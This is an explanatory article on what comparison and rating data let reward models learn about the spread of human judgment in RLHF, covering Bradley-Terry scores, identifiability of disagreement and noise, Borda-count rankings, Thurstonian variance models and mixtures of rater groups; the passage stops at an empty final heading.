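# What training data lets a reward model learn the spread of human judgment

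## What is the spread of human judgment?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores how good people would find a response to a prompt. Developers of chatbots and similar AI systems train it to predict the judgments of raters, the people who label responses. They then train the chatbot to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer directly, and developers can train on the result of the check instead. Most other conversation can't be checked this way, and Wang, He and colleagues note in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) that training there still depends on learned reward models.

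A standard reward model gives each response a single score. Because people disagree about responses, a middling score could mean that everyone found the response mediocre or that half of them loved it and half hated it. A distributional reward model instead outputs a distribution of scores for each response. Whether that distribution matches the real spread of human judgment depends on the training labels and on what "spread" means, since the word covers several quantities that can vary independently.

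### Comparisons, ratings and the Bradley-Terry model

Raters mostly give two kinds of label. In a comparison, a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. In a rating, the rater reads one response and scores it on a scale, such as the 0 to 4 scale for helpfulness in the public dataset HelpSteer2. The item, or thing labeled, is a pair of responses in a comparison and one response in a rating. In some comparisons, raters also indicate how much better one response is. In the experiment behind *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which concerns how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, participants chose among "A much better", "A slightly better", "about the same" and the two matching options for B.

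Most reward models learn from plain comparisons. A comparison contains no score, so training needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let r(A) and r(B) be the scores of the two responses, and let d = r(A) − r(B). The model then gives

P(a rater chooses A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being chosen. A difference of about 0.85 gives the higher-scoring option a 70% chance, and a difference of about 2.2 gives it 90%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If 70 out of 100 raters choose A, the best-fitting difference is the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3, or about 0.85.

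The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every score changes no prediction. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains, a score therefore has no probabilistic meaning on its own.

The formula also assumes a fixed amount of randomness. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, each response has a fixed score plus a random term, and the rater picks the response with the larger total. The random term comes from the same distribution for every response, so the model can account for a divided vote only by moving the two scores closer together. The score difference can be zero for both a pair of equally dull responses and a pair in which each response has raters who strongly prefer it.

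### Vote share, lasting disagreement and score distribution

The simplest measure of spread is the vote share, the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers the first response of a pair. If 70% of raters choose the first response, the vote share is 70%. Raters are divided when the share is near 50% and agree when it is near 0% or 100%. The share can also indicate how strongly a post has some quality. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, discuss the analogous share for yes-or-no labels on a single post. On one reading of a moderation policy, a post is somewhat dehumanizing if 60% of raters find it dehumanizing, and very dehumanizing if 90% do.

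Lasting disagreement is narrower, covering only the differences between raters that would remain if each labeled the same item again. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) defines it exactly. If a rater labeled the same pair many times, afresh each time, with +1 for choosing A and −1 for choosing B, the average of those labels would be that rater's leaning. Lasting disagreement is the variance of these leanings across raters. It is zero when all raters have the same leaning and reaches its maximum of 1 when half always choose A and the other half always choose B.

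A lasting disagreement between raters can come from one rater's factual error rather than a difference in values. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two raters judging the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures. One rater, who knows some medicine, marks it true in both of two trials, and the other marks it false both times.

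Momentary noise is variation in the labels one rater gives the same item on different occasions. Chew and colleagues borrow an example from survey research. Someone who watches three hours of television a day may report two hours on one occasion and four on another, because of poor recall or rounding. Only the difference between this person and someone who watches none would persist over repeated questioning.

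This noise is large for language tasks. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie et al., 2025) found that raters gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four tasks. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 cases. When their original preference had been slight, they preferred the same response in 17 of 29 cases. These samples are small, but they suggest that a good part of the disagreement in an ordinary vote may come from individual raters' own inconsistency.

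The score distribution of a single response is the distribution, over raters, of the scores they would give it. The score distributions of two responses, A and B, do not determine the vote share between them. Suppose half the raters give A a 5 and B a 4, while the other half give A a 2 and B a 1. Everyone prefers A, so the vote share is 100% and there is no lasting disagreement about the pair, even though A's scores run from 2 to 5. Now suppose half the raters give A a 5 and B a 1, while the other half give A a 2 and B a 4. Each response has the same score distribution as before, but the vote share is now 50%.

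Strict and generous raters could plausibly agree on the order of responses while giving them different scores, because people use rating scales differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgments, reports that raters' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and that the proportion of 1s and 5s they gave ranged from 10% to 81%. Some of the spread in scores therefore comes from raters' scoring habits rather than their opinions about the response.

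A reward model's uncertainty from lack of data can also look like spread in its output, though it has nothing to do with raters. The model may output 50% because raters split evenly on such pairs, or because its training data held nothing similar. More data reduces this uncertainty but does not change how raters split. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) uses the standard statistical terms, epistemic uncertainty for what better data or models can reduce and aleatoric uncertainty for what they cannot.

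Both kinds appear in the literature on reward models, sometimes under similar names. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026), the model outputs a distribution over the choice probability. The distribution's concentration reflects the amount of evidence, so its width measures ignorance. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, target the other kind, the spread that comes from hidden context, meaning anything that affects the labels but is missing from the model's input. They point out that this spread would persist with infinite data. Their hidden context includes both the rater's identity and the rater's passing errors, so a distribution learned this way mixes lasting disagreement with momentary noise.

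### Three populations behind one 70–30 vote

The 70% vote share can arise in very different ways. In a wavering population, every rater leans toward A but is unsure, and would choose it 70% of the time if asked repeatedly. In a split population, 70% of raters always choose A and 30% always choose B. In a guessing population, 40% of raters think A is better and always choose it, while the other 60% see no difference and guess because the form has no option for a tie. Half of the guesses are for A, which adds 30 percentage points to the 40.

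| Population | Raters who would switch on a second showing | Lasting disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Wavering | 42% | 0 |
| Split | 0% | 0.84 |
| Guessing | 30% | 0.24 |

The figures follow from the definitions above. A wavering rater switches by choosing A and then B, or B and then A, which has probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. The guessing population shows some lasting disagreement because raters who firmly prefer A differ reliably from raters with no preference. Real populations are presumably mixtures of all three.

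People sometimes guess when they have no opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites sixty years of behavioral research documenting this. A tie option helps, although people differ in how readily they use it. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, one rater never declared a tie and another did so in 25.7% of comparisons.

Suppose that each rater labels the pair once and that the labels are anonymous, meaning the dataset doesn't record who gave them. A researcher could easily misjudge the vote share from ten labels, but a million would put the estimate at almost exactly 70%. Statisticians call the vote share identifiable because only one value would fit unlimited data of this kind. Lasting disagreement is not identifiable from these labels, however many there are, because all three populations produce the same 70–30 stream of votes, as Saravanan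 and colleagues prove. The absolute level of Bradley-Terry scores is not identifiable from comparisons either, since adding ten points to every score would fit them equally well. A different kind of label can make such quantities identifiable.

The difference matters because averaging removes noise but not lasting disagreement. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), standard practice treats disagreement as noise around one fixed preference, which enough labels will reveal. This fits the wavering population, and also tasks such as counting how often a name occurs in a document, an example from *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025). In the split population, more labels only give a more precise estimate of the 30%, and a chatbot trained to give everyone response A always gives those people the response they like less. Siththaranjan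 and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly well-off users prefer not to read about grants for low-income students; training on their votes removes information that the minority badly needs. Saravanan and colleagues propose averaging out the noise if raters waver, personalizing if they are split, and asking again or allowing abstention if they are guessing. Averaging works only if the noise does not lean in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues found that it did lean in two RLHF datasets, and that removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

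### What distributional reward models output

Distributional reward models represent the spread of human judgment in four common forms. Each is a distribution of scores for a single response, and none represents lasting disagreement separately from momentary noise.

- **Mean and variance:** the model outputs the center and width of a bell curve, as in one version from Siththaranjan and colleagues and in the work of Fang and colleagues, and a bell curve has a single peak, so it cannot show two opposed camps.
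- **Probabilities over score bins:** the model assigns a probability to each of a fixed set of scores, as in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), which allows several peaks but no more detail than the bins provide.
- **Quantiles:** the model outputs the scores below which given fractions of the distribution lie, for example the lowest tenth or the lower half, and Dorka trains a separate output layer for each fraction.
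- **Samples:** the model produces individual scores at random, and the collection stands for the distribution; Wang and colleagues turn random noise into a score in a series of small steps and normally draw 32 scores per response.

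## What does one comparison per pair reveal?

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes a typical comparison dataset as a list of triplets, each containing a prompt, the response a rater preferred, and the response that lost. A triplet doesn't identify the rater. If each pair also appears only once, no two raters judge the same pair, so the data never directly show raters disagreeing.

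More labels of the same kind could supply some of the missing information, but not all of it. We can identify the rest by considering a dataset with unlimited anonymous labels on every pair. Anything that remains unknown with that dataset also remains unknown with one label per pair.

### What an anonymous vote leaves open

The wavering, split and guessing populations are not the only ones that fit a 70–30 vote. Saravanan and colleagues prove a theorem that gives the exact range of populations that could lie behind any vote. In their model, a rater looking at a pair has one of three reactions: +1 for preferring A, −1 for preferring B, and 0 for anything else, such as a tie, a refusal or a sense that the two responses can't be compared. The form accepts only A or B, so a rater whose reaction is 0 flips a fair coin. Three numbers then describe the population:

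- μ (mu) is the average direction of preference, meaning the average reaction over all raters. It runs from −1, if everyone always prefers B, to 1, if everyone always prefers A.
- τ (tau) is lasting disagreement, the variance of the raters' leanings.
- α (alpha) is the share of reactions that are really ties or abstentions.

The coin flips favor neither side, so the vote share for A is (1 + μ)/2. Neither τ nor α appears in that formula. Anonymous forced choices therefore fix μ and nothing else, although μ does set limits on the other two:

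α ≤ 1 − |μ|

τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

The first limit holds because ties pull the average toward zero. If a share α of all reactions are 0, the average can't exceed 1 − α in absolute value, even when every other reaction has the same sign.

The second limit follows from the fact that a variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, so τ is the average squared leaning minus μ². A rater who has no preference 30% of the time can have a leaning of at most 0.7 in either direction. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger, so the squared leaning is also at most 0.7. Averaged over all raters, the squared leaning is at most 1 − α, so τ is at most 1 − α − μ².

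The theorem also shows that every combination inside these limits is possible. At the bottom of the range, all raters are alike and τ is 0. At the top, each rater always picks A, always picks B, or is always indifferent. Mixing the two populations in the right proportions gives any value in between without changing the vote.

In the 70–30 case, μ is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. With no hidden ties, τ can range from 0, where every rater wavers, to 1 − 0.16 = 0.84, where the raters form two fixed camps. If 30% of reactions are ties, the maximum drops to 0.54, which occurs when 55% of raters always prefer A, 15% always prefer B and 30% never have a preference. Ties can make up at most 60% of reactions, which limits τ to at most 0.24.

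The limits tighten as the vote becomes more lopsided:

| Vote | μ | Largest possible share of ties | Largest possible lasting disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 70–30 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.84 |
| 90–10 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.36 |
| 99–1 | 0.98 | 2% | 0.04 |

An anonymous 99–1 vote rules out almost all lasting disagreement. A close vote rules out very little, even though that is when a developer would most want to know the cause.

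Raters with no preference may not choose as evenly as a fair coin. Suppose they tend to click the first option, so that 80% of ties go to A, and that two thirds of reactions are ties while the rest divide evenly between A and B. The population favors neither response overall, so μ is 0. Yet A gets 80% of the ties and half of the remaining votes, or 70% of all votes. The data still determine how often raters choose A on this form, but no longer which response people prefer. Saravanan and colleagues show that when the bias is unknown, μ can differ from its apparent value by as much as α.

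### Why no test does better

An analyst who knows that a population is either wavering or split cannot tell which from a set of anonymous votes, because both populations produce every possible set of votes with the same probability. Any procedure for deciding will therefore return "split" equally often in the two cases, so one that correctly identifies a split population 90% of the time will also mislabel a wavering population as split 90% of the time.

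The two error rates always add up to 1, so the larger one is at least one half, which is no better than a coin flip. This holds for any number of labels, so even unlimited votes on the same pair would not help. Saravanan and colleagues extend the proof to datasets with many pairs, as long as the labels stay anonymous.

The same reasoning applies to decisions, such as whether to average out the disagreement or personalize the chatbot. Any rule based only on anonymous votes will choose wrongly at least half the time in one of the two cases. The paper also reports a simulation in which one kind of pair called for averaging, another for personalizing and a third for asking again. All three had the same range of votes. With 512 anonymous labels per pair, a rule that used only those labels stayed near chance.

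An analyst who knows how often raters contradict themselves on similar tasks could guess between the two explanations better than chance. The improvement would come entirely from that outside knowledge, because the votes fit both explanations equally well. Repeat labels from the same rater would determine τ, and a tie option on the form would determine α.

### The average score is also out of reach

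The scores that a reward model learns from anonymous comparisons may not match the average scores that raters would give. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee even the correct order of those averages from such comparisons, and their proof uses only two responses.

In two hypothetical populations, every rater scores response A at 0. In the first, half the raters score B at 3 and half at −1, so B averages 1 and beats A. In the second, half score B at 1 and half at −3, so B averages −1 and loses to A. If raters choose the response they score higher, half choose B in both populations. The comparisons are identical, so any algorithm that uses only them must rank the responses the same way in both populations, and it will be wrong in one.

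The raters in this proof choose without randomness. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves a similar result for any rule in which choice probabilities change smoothly with scores, including the Bradley-Terry model. This result holds even though a rater who chooses with some randomness reveals a little about how strong the preference is.

One of their arguments dilutes the votes of any population of raters by multiplying all their scores by 100 and then adding, for each original rater, 99 raters who score every response at 0. The average scores are unchanged, but 99% of the votes are now coin flips, so every vote share lies between 49.5% and 50.5%. A larger multiplier, with correspondingly more added raters, brings the vote shares arbitrarily close to even. Any ranking of the average scores is therefore possible with nearly even votes,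 and no fixed number of labels lets an algorithm reliably beat guessing.

A vote that is far from even doesn't reveal the size of the average score difference either. Suppose half the raters choose A 99% of the time and the other half choose it 41% of the time, for a vote share of 70%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the score difference is about 4.6 for the first group and about −0.4 for the second, which average to 2.1. If every rater instead chose A 70% of the time, the vote share would be the same, but the average difference would be 0.85, about 40% as large.

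Shirali and colleagues prove a matching result for spread. No method that minimizes a sum of penalties, one for each label, can reliably estimate from anonymous comparisons alone how much score differences vary between raters. Most practical training methods are of this kind. Models that output a mean and a variance avoid this limit only by making further assumptions.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ordinary training recovers the order of the averages if raters' deviations from the average are independent from one response to the next and follow the same distribution for every response, with some mild conditions on its shape. These conditions might roughly hold for responses that differ only in polish. They fail when one response provokes much stronger reactions than another, as information about grants would among students with very different family incomes.

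How much these impossibility results matter depends on whether the average is the right target. Shirali and colleagues argue that it is the natural one, because comparisons fix each rater's scores only up to an added constant, and a weighted sum is essentially the only way to combine the scores into a ranking that doesn't depend on those constants. They also accept that the choice is partly a social and political question, and that in some settings it is doubtful whether people have such scores at all. The results don't affect a developer who only wants to know how people would vote.

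### What training produces instead: the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a standard reward model ranks responses by their Borda count rather than their average score. The Borda count, named after an old voting rule, is a response's average vote share against the other responses. The proof assumes that training pairs are a uniform random sample of all possible pairs, and that the model can give each response any score. Shirali and colleagues show that direct preference optimization, which trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, produces the same ranking.

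With only two responses, ranking by Borda count is just ranking by majority vote. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which 90% of raters slightly prefer B and the other 10% find it offensive:

| | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority (90%) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Minority (10%) | 0.5 | −10 |
| Average | 0.5 | −0.1 |

A has the higher average score. But under the Bradley-Terry formula, raters in the majority choose B about 62% of the time and raters in the minority almost never do, so B wins about 56% of all votes and the reward model ranks it first. If the minority scored B at −1,000 instead of −10, B's average score would fall sharply but its share of the vote would barely change, because raters who already vote against B almost every time have no way to vote against it more strongly.

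This insensitivity also has an advantage. Ranking by the average can favor whichever group has the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues point out could be dangerous.

The Borda count also depends on which other responses were in the comparisons. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two groups of equal size score A at 6 and 3, and B at 1 and 9. B has the higher average and narrowly wins the vote. If the comparisons also include a response C that both groups score at 2, the ranking changes, even though neither group likes C best and nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. A beats C in about 86% of votes and B beats it in only 63%, so A overtakes B, and even unlimited data would not correct this.

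To test how often this happens with realistic opinions, the same paper estimated scores for the answer options in 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions, then varied how often each option appeared in simulated comparisons. The ranking changed for 306 questions, about 20%, and the top option changed for 136. In half of the cases where the ranking could change, shifting less than 23% of the sampling from some options to others was enough to change it. The comparisons were simulated using estimated scores, though the scores were based on real opinions.

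A similar problem arises when raters follow different instructions and the training data doesn't show which ones. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, raters labeled half the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained standard reward models on each half and on both together, which merged two different questions into one score. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7% of the prompts, compared with 52.4% for the model trained on helpfulness labels and 25.1% for the combined model. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness, so dropping the helpfulness labels did not solve the problem.

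### What single labels can teach: the vote share

The vote share is the only kind of spread that a model can learn directly from single comparisons. This depends on how training penalizes the model's predictions. A proper scoring rule grades predicted probabilities so that a forecaster gets the best expected grade by giving the true probability.

The usual penalty is log loss, −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If 70% of raters choose A, the average penalty is 0.61 for a model that predicts 70%, 0.69 for one that predicts 50%, and 0.76 for one that predicts 90%. The average is lowest when the prediction matches the true share of raters. Some penalties that look just as reasonable don't have this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the prediction and the outcome, counted as 1 for A and 0 for B, the model would do best by predicting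 100% whenever most raters preferred A, so it would learn which option was preferred but not by how much.

Standard Bradley-Terry training maximizes the probability of the raters' choices, which is the same as minimizing the log loss. This calculation needs only one label per pair. A model that sees thousands of similar pairs with one label each can't predict the individual votes, so it gets the lowest loss by predicting the proportion that went each way.

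Pukdee and colleagues show that the expected log loss is a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true vote shares and the predicted ones, averaged over the pairs in the data. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero only when they are the same. With unlimited data, training will find the true vote shares if some set of Bradley-Terry scores reproduces them. Otherwise it will find the closest fit that the Bradley-Terry formula allows.

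The second case matters here because divided populations often violate the formula. Suppose a third of raters rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two thirds of the vote. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, so the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Shirali and colleagues show that a population may violate the Bradley-Terry formula even when each rater follows it exactly. A model that reads both responses together and outputs a probability directly doesn't have this restriction.

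Pukdee and colleagues measured the effect of a bad fit in a simulation with 16 items. They trained the same kind of model on votes that followed the Bradley-Terry formula and on votes they had altered to violate it.

| Comparisons | Average error in predicted vote share, formula holds | Average error, formula broken |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 6.9 points | 10.2 points |
| 8,192 | 4.3 points | 8.1 points |
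| 131,072 | 2.8 points | 6.6 points |

More data helped in both cases, but with the formula broken, part of the error would remain however many comparisons the model saw.

Learning from similar pairs also requires training data that contains some. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on pairs from one of the four, UltraFeedback, which covers general instructions. They used another reward model's scores to determine the correct order of each test pair. The model trained on UltraFeedback ordered 82% of the pairs correctly, compared with 74% for the one trained on HH-RLHF. They attribute the lower score partly to HH-RLHF's emphasis on safety. The test measured only the order of responses, but a mismatch between training and test data presumably makes predicted vote shares less accurate too.

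Pooling also makes a predicted share ambiguous. Suppose a model predicts that 70% of raters will prefer the first response, and it makes this prediction for a large group of pairs it can't distinguish. Raters may split 70–30 on every pair, or they may be unanimous on every pair, favoring the first response in 70% of the pairs and the second in the rest. With one label per pair, both situations produce the same data. Telling them apart requires a second rater on the same pairs.

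## How can single comparisons yield a variance estimate?

Some reward models output a variance for every response, even though each pair in their training data has only one label. Because a single label can't show variance, the designers assume a shape for the spread of scores, and training finds the spreads that best fit the labels across many pairs. A well-known example is Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning, which has two versions.

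### From two bell curves to a loss

The mean-and-variance version assumes that the scores for a response follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. A neural network reads the prompt and the response and outputs two numbers: the mean score, m, and the standard deviation, s, which is the square root of the variance. The training loss for a comparison between A and B follows in four steps:

1. A random rater's scores for A and B are independent draws from the two bell curves, and the rater chooses the response with the higher score.
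2. The rater therefore chooses A when A's score minus B's score is above zero. The difference between two independent normal variables is also normal. Its mean is m(A) − m(B), and its variance is the sum of the two variances, s(A)² + s(B)².
3. The probability that this difference is above zero is Φ(gap / total spread). The gap is m(A) − m(B), the total spread is √(s(A)² + s(B)²), and Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x.
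4. The penalty is the log loss for the rater's actual choice.

If the rater chose A, the result is

loss = −ln Φ( (m(A) − m(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) ).

Suppose the means are 2 for A and 1 for B, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.8. The means differ by 1 and the combined standard deviation is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the model predicts an 84% chance that the rater chooses A. The loss is 0.17 if the rater chose A and 1.84 if the rater chose B.

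The categorical version replaces the bell curve with ten evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1, and the network outputs a probability for each. If p(i) is the probability of A's score being the i-th of the ten, and q(j) is the probability of B's score being the j-th, the loss when the rater chose A is

loss = −ln [ sum of p(i)q(j) over all i > j, plus half the sum of p(i)q(i) ].

The first sum covers the combinations in which A scores higher, and the second splits ties evenly. The loss depends only on the order of the ten scores, so squaring every score would change the variances but not the predictions. The variances therefore depend on the choice to space the scores evenly. Siththaranjan and colleagues also add a small bonus for spread-out distributions to stabilize training, which widens the predicted distributions regardless of the votes.

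### What one pair determines

The mean-and-variance loss depends only on the ratio of the gap to the total spread. A gap of 1 with a total spread of 1 gives a choice probability of 0.84, and so does a gap of 2 with a total spread of 2. Even unlimited votes on the pair can't show whether the responses differ slightly and raters mostly agree, or the responses differ a lot and raters vary widely.

The votes also cannot show which response divides people more. Swapping the standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.8 in the example leaves the total spread at 1. The same votes would also fit if A had almost all of the spread and B almost none.

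The problem doesn't come from the bell curve. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, state it for a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which the amount of randomness, q, varies between prompts:

P(a rater chooses A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)) / q)).

Multiplying q and all the scores for a prompt by the same number doesn't change the probability of any choice, so choices determine only the gap between scores divided by q. Extra information about the size of the gaps, which graded comparisons might supply, can sometimes determine the scale.

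### Comparing more responses to the same prompt

Comparing more responses to the same prompt can help, because each response has the same mean and standard deviation in every comparison. With n responses, there are n means and n standard deviations. Adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying all the means and standard deviations by a positive constant, changes no prediction, so two of these numbers can be chosen freely and 2n − 2 are unknown. Each pair of responses gives one vote share, for a total of n(n − 1)/2.

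| Responses | Unknown means and standard deviations | Vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 8 | 10 |

Determining all the unknowns therefore takes at least four responses, with votes on every pair. Suppose a prompt has three plain replies, one poor, one fair and one good, with mean scores of 0, 1 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1. A fourth reply is a joke with a mean of 1, like the fair reply, but a standard deviation of 3. If all scores are normal and independent, the votes come out as follows:

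| | Against the poor reply | Against the fair reply | Against the good reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair reply | 76% | – | 24% |
| Joke | 62% | 50% | 38% |

The good reply also beats the poor one with 92% of the vote. The joke ties with the fair reply, but its other results are closer to even because some raters love it and others hate it. No rater gives a score, but the equations for all six vote shares have only one solution, apart from the choice of zero point and scale. In that solution, the joke's standard deviation is three times that of the plain replies.

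Having enough vote shares doesn't guarantee a variance estimate. If all the responses have the same mean, every vote is 50–50 whatever their spreads, whether there are four responses or forty.

Psychologists have worked on this problem for almost a century. Louis Thurstone's 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment* set out five cases of a model in which people compare noisy impressions of two things. Thurstone later explained in *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* that Case III lets the spreads of those impressions differ, while Case V assumes they are equal. In *A Solution for Case III of the Law of Comparative Judgment*, Burros and Gibson (1954) solved Case III without assuming that the spreads are nearly equal.

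Estimating unequal spreads from comparisons is therefore an established idea, but Thurstone had different data in mind. In its basic form, his 1927 law applies to one observer who compares each pair often enough to produce a proportion. The spread is then how much that person's judgment varies from moment to moment. The same equations, applied to single votes from many raters, give a spread that also includes lasting disagreement between raters.

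### When a rater's scores are correlated

The answer for the joke relies on three assumptions: normal scores, a common scale for all the responses, and independence between a rater's scores for any two of them. Independence is doubtful, since a strict rater may score both responses low and a generous one may score both high. Without it, the variance of the difference is

s(A)² + s(B)² − 2ρ s(A)s(B),

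where ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two scores, from −1 to 1.

Suppose two responses each have a standard deviation of 1, and A's mean is 0.5 higher. If their scores are independent, 64% of raters choose A. If the scores have a correlation of 0.9, most of the variation cancels out when a rater compares the responses, and 87% choose A. A model that assumed independence and was given the 0.5 gap would then estimate standard deviations of about 0.32. If raters have opposed tastes and the correlation is −0.9, only 60% choose A, and the model would overestimate the standard deviations at about 1.38.

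Correlation could also explain the votes on the joke. If all four replies have a standard deviation of 2.24, with a correlation of 0.8 between any two plain replies and none between the joke and the others, all six vote shares stay exactly the same. So the joke may divide raters three times as much as the plain replies do, or all four replies may divide raters equally, and raters who score one plain reply highly may tend to score the other plain replies highly too.

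This ambiguity is well known in statistics. Tsai, in *Remarks on the Identifiability of Thurstonian Ranking Models*, notes that the Case III and Case V descriptions of comparison data are not unique. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, gives a three-item example with two populations, one where the scores are independent with variances of 1 and another where they are correlated with variances of 0.75, 1.5 and 1.25. The difference between any two items has a variance of 2 in both, so if the means also match, comparisons can't distinguish the populations.

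Adding more responses doesn't solve the problem. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) proves that with three or more responses and normal, possibly correlated scores, infinitely many combinations of means, variances and correlations produce the same vote shares, even after fixing the zero point and the overall scale. With n responses, there are n − 2 more unknowns than vote shares, so the gap grows as responses are added.

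They also prove that asking raters to choose the best of three responses supplies the missing information, because the choice reflects one rater's opinions of all three at once. MIT News' *When it comes to predicting people's preferences* describes a practical version, in which many people rank three options and a computer merges the results. But even rankings can't show the part of the spread that comes from some raters scoring more strictly than others, because adding the same amount to all of one rater's scores never changes that rater's ranking.

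Assuming that scores follow a normal distribution can also produce errors. In the earlier example, every rater scores A at 0 and B at either 3 or −1. B's scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, so the normal formula predicts that B will win 69% of the vote. B actually wins 50%, so a mean-and-variance model trained on that vote would give the two responses the same mean.

### Assuming groups of raters instead

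Other researchers assume that raters fall into a few groups, each with its own Bradley-Terry scores. Statisticians call this a mixture model. With two groups, the vote share for A is

p × (A's vote share in group 1) + (1 − p) × (A's vote share in group 2),

where p is the fraction of raters in group 1.

With n responses, each of the two groups has n − 1 free scores, so including p there are 2n − 1 unknowns. Four responses give six vote shares, too few to determine seven unknowns. Five responses give ten vote shares for nine unknowns, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that five are enough. Votes on all the pairs determine both groups' scores and sizes, but not which group to call the first.

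The proof allows for exceptions, but scores picked at random would have zero probability of being one. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) calls this generic identifiability, as opposed to strict identifiability, which allows no exceptions.

The mixture model can separate lasting disagreement from momentary noise because the Bradley-Terry formula fixes how much each group wavers on every pair. The model attributes any variation the formula can't explain to differences between the groups, so the separation is only as trustworthy as the formula. This is consistent with the theorem that anonymous votes can't separate the two, because that theorem puts no restriction on how a rater's choices on one pair relate to the same rater's choices on another.

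Zhang and colleagues' proof covers exactly two groups and assumes unlimited votes, leaving open how many votes a practical method would need. Without such a strong assumption, comparisons alone may not be enough to separate groups with different preferences, according to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), which cites *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026). This is a reason to collect richer labels.

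One option is to collect rankings. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings, and *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) proves that two-group mixtures over four or more items are identifiable if people rank their top three.

### How a neural network fills in for missing comparisons

Datasets for training chatbots rarely contain four or five responses to the same prompt with every pair compared. Khorasani and colleagues note that most prompts in their training data have just one distinct pair of responses. That is far too little data to estimate a separate mean and variance for each response.

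A neural network applies the same weights to every prompt, so similar texts tend to get similar outputs. Suppose that across thousands of prompts, jokes both beat poor replies and lose to good replies less often than fair replies do. The network can fit these votes by giving jokes a large variance. In effect, a joke about taxes and a joke about gardening count as the same response, so votes on different prompts together provide the comparisons that no single prompt could.

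The substitution fails if the similarity is superficial. Jokes about gardening may amuse nearly everyone while jokes about taxes divide opinion. A network that hasn't learned this difference will predict the same variance for both, which is too high for the gardening jokes and too low for the tax jokes.

Comparison data also leave the scale of each prompt's scores undetermined. Cattelan points out that researchers can combine two comparison studies, such as two studies of drinks, only if at least one item appears in both. Otherwise nothing connects the two sets of scores. Each prompt in a typical dataset is like a separate study, because raters never compare responses to different prompts. Multiplying all the means and standard deviations for one prompt by ten would change none of the predicted votes. The common scale comes from the training settings and the network's tendency to treat similar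 inputs alike. A claim that answers about abortion have twice the variance of answers about cooking depends on that scale.

Khorasani and colleagues trained a small network to estimate the amount of randomness for each prompt, using labels that also recorded how strongly raters preferred a response. They kept the estimates between 0.5 and 2 and fixed their geometric mean at 1. They warn that the estimates may reflect rater uncertainty, task difficulty, or errors in the models used to produce them.

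### What the experiments detected

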